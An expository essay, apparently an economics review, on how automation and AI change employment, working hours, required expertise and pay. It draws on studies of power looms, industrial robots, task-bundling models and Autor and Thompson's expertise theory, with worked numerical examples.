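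Bessen's *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* concludes that machines eliminated some of the weavers' skills and raised the return to skill in the tasks that remained. This supports the claim that the remaining work becomes harder and more valuable, but only over decades. The finding also concerns factory weavers, many of whom had never worked a handloom.

### When one firm grows and the industry shrinks

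Power looms reached the silk factories of Fukui, in Japan, about a century later, and the surviving records are much better. Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2025), in *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics*, used annual data on 1,317 factories from 1904 to 1914 to compare those that adopted the looms with others in the same town or village that did not. A weaver with power looms produced two to three times as much as before. Adopters kept about as many women weavers, employed roughly 50% more men, mainly as mechanics, and paid both groups about 10% more.

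Women's employment across the industry fell by 20–30%, although a study of only the factories that adopted the power loom would suggest that no weavers lost their jobs to it. The losses came from low-wage, low-productivity factories, which closed because the adopters undercut them and pushed up wages. Average real wages in the industry rose by more than 20%, partly because the worst-paying employers had closed.

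A simple example shows how both results can hold. Ten factories each employ 100 people and sell 100 bolts of cloth a week. One buys machines that halve the labour needed for each bolt, lowers its price and triples its sales to 300 bolts, so it now needs 150 workers. But total sales rise only from 1,000 bolts to 1,100, which leaves 800 for the other nine factories. Those nine now need 800 workers instead of 900, so the industry employs 950 people, 50 fewer than before. To keep all 1,000 jobs, the industry would have had to sell 1,150 bolts.

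Comparing the adopter with its rivals is even more misleading, because it sets the adopter's 50% gain against the rivals' 11% loss and so counts the rivals' lost jobs in the adopter's favour.

Industrial robots in France followed the same pattern. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 firms in *Competing with Robots*. The 598 that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Hours worked at the adopters rose by 10.9%, MIT News reports, but a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use went with a 3.2% fall in employment across the industry. Adopters were also larger and faster-growing than their competitors, so some of them might have expanded and hired more even without robots.

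### Jobs in the rest of the economy

Even an industry-wide loss does not settle what happens to total employment, because cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend elsewhere. Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, tried to measure the whole chain for 238 regions in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. They studied technology that takes over routine tasks, such as those of clerks and machine operators, and separated three effects on employment:

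| Effect | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Machines replace people in routine tasks | −6.0 million |
| Lower prices increase sales of goods and services traded between regions | +9.1 million |
| People spend the extra income on local services | +16.6 million |
| Total | +19.6 million |

The sectors that automated gained about three million jobs on net, and most of the growth came in sectors such as shops, restaurants, schools and health care. Many of the new jobs were therefore not the harder work left over from the automated jobs. If a clerk loses a job and a waiter gains one, total employment stays the same, whether or not the clerk finds other work.

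These figures are model estimates, and the 90% range for the total runs from 4 million to 102 million jobs. The central estimate is nearly as large as the total growth in employment in those countries over the period, 23 million. It assumes that people spend profits and other non-wage income in the region that generated them. When Gregory and colleagues assumed instead that none of this income was spent locally, the gain shrank to 12.2 million, with a range that included a loss of 6 million. The number of jobs automation creates therefore depends heavily on who receives the savings.

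The measure of technology is also indirect. The researchers inferred automation from the slower growth of routine occupations, about 2.8% a year below the rest, but other causes, such as moving work abroad, could contribute to that gap. Their elasticity of demand, about 1.5, describes how readily buyers switch between the products of different regions, so some of one region's extra sales may have been taken from others.

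The unadjusted data are less encouraging than the model. Regions that started with a larger share of routine jobs did worse in traded sectors and better in local services, with no clear difference in total employment. Gregory and colleagues also cite studies of industrial robots, some of which found clear job losses and others small gains.

In the United States, the balance between displacing workers and creating new work for them seems to have worsened. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used industry data to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades than before. They found that machines had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while the economy had created fewer *new tasks*, or new kinds of work for people. Productivity had also grown more slowly, so there were smaller cost savings to pass on to buyers.

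## Where the freed time goes inside a job

Job counts for an industry or a region leave out how people spend the working day. When AI cuts the law office's drafting from six hours to one, a lawyer can use the other five to take on more contracts, negotiate the current one more carefully or check the AI's draft. The lawyer may also go home early, or lose the job because the office no longer needs so many hours.

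### When task qualities multiply

In 1986 the failure of one rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. Many products are worth little unless every step goes well, so Kremer multiplied the qualities of the steps instead of adding them, as Imas explains. Suppose a product takes ten steps, and quality means the chance that a worker gets a step right. Raising that chance from 95% to 99% at every step raises the share of sound products from about 60% to about 90%.

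Good work on one step is therefore worth more when the other steps also go well. Kremer applied this to the people in a firm. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends the model to workers who each do two tasks, and Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, put the multiplication inside a single job. Their worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. The best plan is to split the time evenly, which gives an output of

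(ah/n)^n

Machines then take over k of the tasks and do them at quality θ. The worker spreads the same h hours over the remaining n − k tasks, and output becomes

θ^k · (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

For example, an analyst might spend four hours on a report, with one hour each on collecting data, calculating, writing and presenting (n = 4, h = 4, a = 1). Each task has quality 1, so output is 1. If software takes over the data collection and calculations, also at quality 1, the analyst can spend two hours each on writing and presenting. Doing so raises the quality of both to 2 and output to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. This gain in quality on the tasks people keep is called the *focus effect*.

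The software can even be worse than the analyst was. At θ = 0.5, half the analyst's original standard, output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, the same as before. The table gives the results for other numbers of automated tasks:

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output if θ = 1 | Quality θ at which output stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
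| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 1 |

If the software works at quality 1, automating a third task does not raise output. By then the analyst does that task at quality 2, so handing it to the software halves its quality, which cancels the doubling of quality on the last task. If the software did all four tasks, output would fall back to 1, though the employer would no longer have to pay the analyst.

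The model also gives a reason firms might adopt AI in jumps. Automating one task adds 1.37 units of output, and automating a second adds another 1.63. If the software for each task costs the equivalent of 1.4 units, automating one task loses money, but automating both adds 3 units for a cost of 2.8.

Half of the analyst's job would count as exposed on a simple exposure score. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because automating some tasks makes the remaining work more valuable and can raise workers' incomes. But a report of the original quality now takes the analyst only two hours, so if clients don't want better reports, the firm has to sell twice as many to keep everyone busy.

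### How much extra attention is worth

In the example, doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality. If quality grew only with the square root of time, automating the same two tasks would double output instead of quadrupling it. If an hour was already enough to write the report properly, a second hour would add nothing. When quality means the chance of getting a step right, it can't exceed 100%.

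The focus effect is therefore likely to be largest in work that usually gets too little attention. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the examples of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, and a radiologist who moves from routine sorting of scans to complex diagnosis. Both examples are plausible, but Gans does not measure how much the quality of their work improves.

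Automating some tasks frees little time because workers learn from doing them. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models jobs in which practice at one task makes people better at related ones. A lawyer might keep drafting some contracts by hand to stay good at spotting flaws in other people's drafts. In the model, automating the first few tasks of a closely linked group has little or no effect on output, and the large gain comes when machines can do the rest of the group.

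Workers may also lose tasks that they do better than AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study production as a sequence of steps, some of which AI performs in an unbroken chain. They show that a firm can minimise its costs by leaving a step in the chain even if a person would do it better. For example, if AI collects the data, does the calculations and writes the report, handing the calculations to an analyst may cost the firm more than it gains. They also find that, in practice, AI is more likely to perform a step when it performs the neighbouring steps. People are then left partly with the tasks that fall outside the chain, which may not be the ones that benefit most from human attention.

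### When the faster task takes up more of the day

Workers may also spend more time on a task once it becomes faster. Suppose a salesperson can win customers by email or by telephone. If AI doubles the number of good emails the salesperson can write in an hour, they may stop telephoning and write emails all day.

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, show that the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. In Steele and Cruz's formula for software and analysts' time, σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). For two equally important tasks, if every hour on a task is as productive as the last, a worker who wants to maximise output divides the day so that

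time on task 1 ÷ time on task 2 = (speed at task 1 ÷ speed at task 2)^(σ − 1)

A worker who is equally fast at the two tasks spends four hours of an eight-hour day on each. If the worker becomes twice as fast at the first task, the time spent on it rises to about 7.5 hours when the tasks are close substitutes (σ = 5) and falls to about 3.3 hours when they are strong complements (σ = 0.5). The full model also allows for workers who cannot easily move effort between tasks, which changes the size of the shift but not its direction.

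The dividing line for σ is 1, as it was for an industry's price elasticity, and Koren and colleagues describe a σ above 1 as a Jevons paradox within knowledge work. The O-ring formula has a σ of exactly 1, so a worker who gets faster at a task still spends the same time on it. The focus effect appears only when the machine takes over the task.

With current AI, the worker usually still has to write instructions and review the results. Koren and colleagues therefore treat AI as a co-worker whose supervision takes up the worker's own time. The worker adopts the tool only if an hour of supervising it produces more value than an hour of unaided work. As the tool improves, each hour of supervision produces more, but the total time spent supervising can rise or fall. A salesperson may end up supervising AI-written emails all day. A lawyer cannot sell a draft that nobody has negotiated, so better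 drafting software should reduce the time spent supervising drafts and leave more for negotiation.

This assumes that workers choose the mix of tasks that maximises output. An employer who sets a quota of drafts could keep the lawyer supervising AI even when another hour of negotiation would be worth more.

### Amodei's last 10 per cent

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a popular version of the focus argument at a company event on 5 May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei mentioned both the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If a tenth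 of the work still takes as long as before, the job can get at most ten times faster.

Suppose a law office spends ten hours on each of 100 contracts, and AI takes over all but one hour of negotiation per contract. The lawyers still have 1,000 hours of work if orders rise to 1,000 contracts, if they spend ten hours negotiating each of the original 100, or if they handle 400 and spend two and a half hours negotiating each. In general, the factor by which orders grow, multiplied by the factor by which time on the remaining task grows, has to equal ten. If the product is less than ten, the office needs fewer people.

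The O-ring formula produces Amodei's tenfold gain even if the number of orders stays the same. If nine of ten equal tasks are automated at their original quality, the worker spends ten times as long on the last task and output rises tenfold. But clients have to value the extra care enough to pay for it, and few would pay for ten hours of negotiation on a contract that used to need one.

If the office relies on extra orders instead and demand is weak, total hours fall further than they did when AI halved the work. At an elasticity of 0.5, with wages as the only cost, orders rise just 3.2-fold and total hours fall by 68%, compared with 29% before.

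Supervision can fill the day too, but it reduces the productivity gain. If each contract needs two hours of checking on top of the remaining hour, lawyers become 3.3 times as productive rather than ten times, and orders need to grow only 3.3-fold to keep them busy.

Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". He said companies could either do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which takes creativity. His public forecasts have varied. A year earlier he had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and he returned to such warnings in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs.

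Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its AI model Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The last 10% of the work may then fill the day for employees who stay, even as their company needs fewer people.

### Working hours since AI arrived

Payroll records show little about how AI changes the working day. As Gans notes, two jobs can have the same wage and paid hours but differ in the tasks people do and the total time they work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the American Time Use Survey, in which each respondent records one day's activities in 15-minute steps. The main sample covers about 124,000 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector.

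To study ChatGPT, released in November 2022, the paper compares the change in hours between 2022 and 2023 across occupations with different exposure to generative AI. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. The average working week in the sample was 35.2 hours.

That is a surprisingly large change for the technology's first full year. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which a third of organisations were using generative AI in 2023. If the share of workers using it differed by a third between the more and less exposed occupations, each user would have had to work about 11 hours longer to produce the average difference. Other changes in office work after the pandemic may explain some of that difference.

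The estimates are smaller over a longer period. Between 2004 and 2023, the same difference in exposure to AI in general was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. When the researchers compared each occupation with itself over time, the figure was 1.15 hours. They measured exposure by comparing descriptions of an occupation's tasks with AI patents, so they don't know which respondents used AI or what those respondents did with the additional hours.

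Jiang and colleagues found that people worked longer where AI complemented their work and made them more productive, a result they themselves compare to Jevons's argument. They found little relation between an occupation's exposure to AI and the number of people employed in it, so the longer hours are unlikely to have come from covering for dismissed colleagues. Together, these results imply more total labour in exposed occupations.

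But some of the extra work may reflect closer supervision and weak bargaining power rather than rising demand. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more after 2020 in those more exposed to AI monitoring. The increase was also larger where a few employers dominated hiring, which left workers with less power to turn higher productivity into time off.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports a randomised trial of more than 7,000 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of the workers' other tasks. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about the tool's effect than a comparison of occupations, but a worker may have little chance to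 reorganise the job if colleagues and clients keep working as before.

About a third of US survey respondents who had used AI at work in the previous week said it cut one or two hours from their tasks, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). CBS News adds that a quarter saved less than an hour, 15% saved three hours and 15% saved four. These are workers' own estimates, and they don't show what people did with the time.

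### More output, harder problems and checking

Anthropic's study of its own staff gives more detail about how freed time is used, but the workplace is unusual because the company builds the AI, encourages everyone to use it and has been growing quickly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts.

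Some of that output was work people would otherwise have skipped. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have happened without AI. This is the Jevons argument on the scale of a single job, since more projects became worth doing when each took less time. AI replaced or sped up the other 73%, which they would have done anyway.

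*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that employees take on harder problems as soon as a new model arrives. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Company growth explains part of the increase, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone, which may mean they spend more time on coordination and decisions. Meetings are not necessarily harder or more valuable than the coding they displace.

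The division of labour in coding sessions fits this account. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions and finds that people usually decide what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Programmers made both kinds of decision before AI, so the sessions show which kind people kept, but not whether they now plan better or spend longer planning.

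Managing AI has become a substantial task. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked a combined six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by doing what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor the agents. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude.

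Checking may be hardest to avoid where AI saves the most time. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, although those tasks also bring the largest productivity gains. An expert can make a quick research summary useful by spotting its errors, and programmers face a similar bottleneck when they review AI-written code.

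Waiting for people accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic, so the sessions would take a fifth as long if employees responded instantly. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle lawyer, so a long wait justifies hiring more people only if the delayed work is worth more than their wages.

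## Whether the remaining work needs more skill and pays more

Harder work pays better only if few people can do it. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) built a theory of automation on this point and tested it on four decades of US data. They argue that automating a job's easy tasks makes the job harder and better paid, while automating its expert tasks makes it easier and worse paid.

### The hardest task decides who can enter

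Autor and Thompson place all tasks on one scale, from those anyone can do to those that need the most training. Each worker has a level of expertise, e, and can do a task of difficulty t only if

e ≥ t

Someone who can do a hard task can do every easier one. An occupation combines tasks of different difficulty, and if employers can't split the tasks that machines don't do among workers, each worker must do all of them.

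Suppose a bookkeeper files receipts (skill level 0), adds up accounts (level 3) and resolves disputed payments (level 7). Only people at level 7 or above can hold the job. If software adds up the accounts, the bookkeeper has time to resolve more disputes. People below level 7 still can't do the job, so pay rises as long as customers want the extra output. If the software resolves the disputes instead, anyone at level 3 or above can do the rest. More people take the job and pay falls, even though each bookkeeper gets more done than before.

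In the full model, automation starts with the least demanding tasks that require training and moves on to more demanding ones. Pay in an occupation rises as each of these tasks is automated, until the last one. Automating that task lowers pay to the level of jobs open to everyone, and employment in the occupation jumps. In this model, automation always increases total output but always leaves some workers worse off.

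The model does not quite show that a harder job has fewer qualified workers. The bookkeeper's job already required level 7 before the software arrived, so losing an easier task disqualifies nobody. In the model, the number of people in such an occupation stays the same, though it falls relative to occupations that have opened up. Autor and Thompson's essay on AI, *Beyond Job Displacement*, goes further and says that automating the simpler tasks "winnows out less expert workers". That could happen if clerks who were poor at resolving disputes used to get by on routine work, but the formal model does not include such clerks.

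### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Two office jobs that computers transformed illustrate the theory. Accounting clerks used to record transactions, reconcile bank statements and compile tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, kept inventories and calculated prices. Software took over much of this routine work in both jobs. It left the accounting clerks with problems that require specialised knowledge, and the inventory clerks mostly with counting, weighing and shelving. Autor and Thompson give these figures for the United States, with pay adjusted for inflation:

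| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.538 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change | −31% | +175% |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change | +39% | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less in 2018. An exposure score that counted routine tasks would have classed both occupations as at risk, but would not have predicted that their pay would move in opposite directions.

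Each occupation fits only one of the two claims in the Jevons argument. Accounting clerks' work became harder and more valuable but shrank, while inventory work grew but became easier and paid less. Combined employment rose from 2.16 to 2.59 million, and all of the growth was in inventory work. If hours per worker did not change, employers' total spending on accounting clerks fell by about 5% in real terms, while spending on inventory clerks more than doubled.

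Easier entry may not explain all the growth in inventory jobs, because online retailers such as Amazon also needed far more warehouse workers. Cheaper stock-keeping helped those retailers expand, so part of the growth could be a Jevons effect, though in work that needed less skill.

The figures also cover bookkeepers, whom Slok's example of accountants and Excel leaves out. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by 510,000. Accountants would have had to gain at least that many jobs to keep total employment in the two occupations from falling. Even then, many of the clerks would not have qualified for the new jobs.

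### Measuring expertise from words

To test the theory beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task requires. Specialists use rare words such as "elasticity" because they save a long explanation, and these words usually belong to one field. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on many subjects, so it is a weaker sign of specialist knowledge.

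The scores come from a 1995 guide to the words in American school and college texts, which rates each word by

frequency index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is how often the word appears, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" has an index of 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which means that "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100 so that rarer words score higher. They then average the scores over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. They also correct for words like "mop", which is uncommon in print but hardly a sign of training, using a list of 3,000 words that most children know by about the age of ten.

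The measure tracks pay better than one might expect. An occupation whose expertise score was one standard deviation higher paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. The gaps were still about 14% and 17% after adjusting for workers' education. But the measure also produces some odd errors. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Among managers, higher scores go with lower pay, probably because descriptions of senior jobs use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

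Autor and Thompson measured how jobs had changed by comparing the US government's 1977 dictionary of occupations with its 2018 database. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so the researchers used a language model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added.

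File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained that of typing data into a computer, which is arguably the same task on a newer machine. Removing old tasks raised the average expertise the job required by 0.23 standard deviations and adding new ones lowered it by 0.28, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

### Better pay, fewer jobs

Autor and Thompson compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Their main estimates, relative to other occupations, are:

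| Change in an occupation over a decade | Hourly pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks grows by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

The first row is a problem for anyone who makes both Jevons claims. In these data, occupations whose work became more expert paid better but lost jobs relative to others. The fall in jobs was larger than the rise in pay, so the total earnings of workers in these occupations fell relative to other occupations.

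Pay and employment rose together in occupations that gained more tasks than they lost. Autor and Thompson interpret a gain in tasks as greater demand for an occupation's work, and a rise in the expertise required as a limit on who can do it. An occupation could therefore become harder, better paid and larger if it gained enough new expert tasks, but automating its easy tasks would not be enough.

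Changes in expertise alone account for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations and 2% of the differences in employment growth. Across all US workers, the removal and addition of tasks raised average expertise by only about 0.03 standard deviations in 38 years, which would correspond to about half a per cent more pay at the estimated rate.

Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if the lowest-paid clerks leave. Autor and Thompson found signs that both the mix of workers and the pay of those who stayed had changed, but could not confidently measure the two effects separately.

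To get closer to cause and effect, they calculated how much each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Expertise would have risen in 173 occupations and fallen in 127. Pay then tended to rise in the occupations predicted to gain expertise and fall in those predicted to lose it. This is stronger evidence than comparing changes in expertise and pay over the same period, because the prediction uses only the 1977 tasks.

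The evidence on employment is weaker. Occupations that stood to gain expertise lost a significant number of jobs only when Autor and Thompson excluded four occupations where employment had collapsed, among them telephone operators and textile machine operators. They left these out because the theory assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of the theory, but AI could create more occupations like these.

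### Too few clerks or too little demand

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the clerks, that employers could find enough qualified people but already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for every occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. But a company generally needs only one set of accounts, however cheap bookkeeping becomes. An employer that needs fewer clerks may keep the most skilled ones, which raises average pay.

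The size of the job losses somewhat supports this explanation. In Autor and Thompson's model, an occupation that loses its easier tasks shrinks only relative to others, but the number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third. A shortage of qualified people could still have contributed if the job came to require knowledge that many of the old clerks lacked.

The two explanations have different implications for training. If a shortage of qualified people limited employment, training more clerks would have created jobs, although it would also have lowered pay. If demand was the limit, most of the newly trained clerks would have competed for the same positions. Pay and employment figures alone cannot show which explanation is right, but records of how much bookkeeping companies bought as it became cheaper, and how long they took to fill vacancies, would help.

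### When AI takes the expert part

Older software followed rules that programmers wrote out, so it mostly took over routine tasks. AI learns from examples, so it can also do things that people know how to do but can't fully explain, such as recognising a face or making a persuasive argument. Autor and Thompson suggest asking whether AI will automate an occupation's expert or inexpert tasks.

The answer can differ between people who use the same tool. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor and a central skill for an editorial assistant. In the law office, drafting a standard contract may be routine for a partner but most of what a new associate can offer. A drafting tool could therefore raise the partner's pay and lower the associate's.

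AI that diagnoses complex conditions would take over part of doctors' most expert work. Autor and Thompson expect downward pressure on doctors' pay, and they expect nurse practitioners to take on work that only doctors do now, perhaps for higher pay. Patients in rural areas with few specialists could benefit. However, the law often restricts what nurse practitioners may do, even when software would enable them to do more, and Autor and Thompson expect doctors' organisations to resist any change.

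Automation's effect on a job's skill and pay can also reverse over time. Inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, which made the jobs easier to fill. Amazon now plans to use robots for much of the physical work that remained, and the jobs left may be fewer, more technical and better paid. Accounting clerks' jobs could instead become less skilled and worse paid if AI becomes able to solve the problems that earlier software left to them.

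### Whether AI narrows the gap between workers

In experiments, AI has often helped less skilled workers most. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) cites four such studies published between 2023 and 2026. In one, AI substantially improved the work of less experienced customer service agents. Autor and Thompson attribute this to faster learning, but suspect that the partnership between workers and AI may not last. In chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat computers playing alone, until better software made the human partner unnecessary.

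These experiments compare performance on a given task, and a change in performance is only the first step towards a change in wages. Novices who catch up with experts produce more, but many of them can now compete for the same jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe the result as a race between productivity, which raises an occupation's pay, and the loss of scarcity, which lowers it.

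Althoff and Reichardt built a model of the whole labour market to estimate the outcome. In the model, AI can speed up a task, take it over, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. Workers can change occupation, and they learn by doing tasks slightly beyond them. The researchers used language models to rate what AI could do to each task, and estimated workers' skills from a US survey that has followed the same people since 1979.

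In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%. A ratio of 5, for example, would fall to 3.8. Most of the narrowing comes from simplification, which opens jobs to workers who previously lacked the skills for them. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most, as happened to inventory clerks.

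These results assume that everyone adopts AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to do so. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, which is highest for these workers, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but the gain in average wages shrinks to 0.3%. Adoption costs therefore affect the predicted gain in average wages much more than the predicted narrowing of wage gaps.

Simplification also gives people less reason to learn, so average skill levels fall in the model, which holds back growth. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Among college subjects, engineering and architecture gain value and law loses it. This fits poorly with the hope that cheaper contracts will make legal expertise more valuable, although the model's broad skill categories may miss the specific skills of a good negotiator.

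### Winners and losers within one occupation

Autor and Thompson's single scale of expertise can't describe two lawyers who are equally good overall but have different strengths. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a separate skill level for each kind of task. When AI takes over a task, the worker divides the freed time among the other tasks in proportion to their importance. The worker's pay then changes as follows:

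change in log pay = change common to the occupation + share × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

Here "share" is the fraction of working time that the automated task used to take, and skills are in logarithms.

AI can lower one lawyer's pay and raise another's even if both have the same exposure to it. Suppose two lawyers each spend 30% of their time on documents and 70% with clients. One is 50% more productive than the average lawyer with documents and average with clients, while the other is average with documents and 50% more productive with clients. If AI takes over the documents, the first lawyer's pay falls by about 11% and the second's rises by about 13%, before any change common to all lawyers.

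Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds of task. They estimated people's skills from pay and job choices in the same long-running survey that Althoff and Reichardt used. They then assumed that AI automates part of each kind of task, based on existing ratings of what language models can do.

In the resulting projections, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average and those in highly exposed occupations lose. People tend to choose jobs that suit their strengths. A little automation lets them concentrate on what they do best, but a lot may take over the task they chose the job for. People who stay in highly exposed occupations have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Many of those who lose stay because the other jobs they might take rely on the same skills, so their prospects worsen there too.

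The value of social skills and skilled manual work rises in these projections, while the value of analytical skills falls. The remaining work may therefore be more demanding in ways that some highly trained people are not prepared for. Freund and Mann find that low earners gain more from AI than high earners do, because high earners tend to have stronger analytical skills. Althoff and Reichardt also project narrower wage gaps, but in their model mathematical skills hold their value fairly well. The two studies classify skills differently, so it is hard to tell how far they disagree.

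Neither study measures AI's actual effect on pay, and the projections depend on how the model represents job changes. In the 2025 version of their paper, Freund and Mann held the prices of each occupation's output fixed and assumed that AI fully automated one task, processing and analysing records. Pay fell for workers who left the most exposed occupations, rose for many who stayed, and rose most for people who moved into those occupations. But the model had only 18% of workers staying in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey data, so it probably overstated how easily people could move into better-paid work.

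## Whether the job stays in one piece: bank tellers and task bundles

Autor and Thompson predict that a bookkeeper earns more once software adds up the accounts, but their prediction assumes that the employer can't divide the remaining tasks. An employer who can divide them might give the filing to a cheaper clerk and the disputed payments to an outside specialist, and no longer need a bookkeeper. Customers may also find a way to do without the service. Workers therefore gain from keeping the harder tasks only if the employer keeps the remaining tasks in one job and people still want the service.

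### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job made up of two tasks, one of which AI can do. In a *weak bundle* the tasks are cheap to separate, so AI takes over the task it can do and the job narrows to the other one. In a *strong bundle* they are costly to separate, so a person still does the whole job, and AI makes them better at it by helping with one task.

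Suppose a travel agent spends ten hours on a complicated trip, six searching and booking and four advising the customer. With AI as an assistant, the agent can do all of this in eight hours. If AI does the searching and booking alone, the agent needs only the four hours for advice, plus some time to find out what the AI has booked and why. The agency will separate the tasks if this catching up takes less than four hours. If it takes one hour, the agent's total falls to five, but if it takes five, the total would be nine, so the agency keeps the job whole.

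If wages are the agency's only cost and it passes on the full saving, total hours change as follows:

| | Hours per trip | Change in total hours, elasticity 0.5 | Change in total hours, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bundle (one hour to catch up) | 5 | −29% | +41% |
| Strong bundle (five hours to catch up) | 8 | −11% | +12% |

Strong bundling reduces workers' losses when demand is inelastic, but limits their gains when demand is elastic. This is why Garicano and colleagues find that AI displaces workers in weak bundles only when demand is inelastic enough. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* omits this condition when it summarizes the theory as AI replacing weakly bundled jobs much faster than strongly bundled ones.

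Bundling also affects how revenue is divided. In a strong bundle, the travel agent still sells the customer a complete trip and keeps most of the revenue. In a weak one, the agent sells only advice, and part of the price goes to whoever supplies the booking system. Pay can fall further if many people can do the remaining work. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano called what remains "shells" of jobs and argued that the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation.

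### Why some tasks are hard to separate

One of the three reasons Garicano gives in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* is that nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. A call about a simple software bug may uncover a serious problem with the customer's account, and passing the caller back and forth between AI and a person takes time. Wu studied a customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed people to notice what customers were not saying outright and to keep angry ones from complaining on social media. A senior manager said that if these tasks were split off, "the coordination cost would be too high". That is one manager's judgement about one firm, and better AI could change it.

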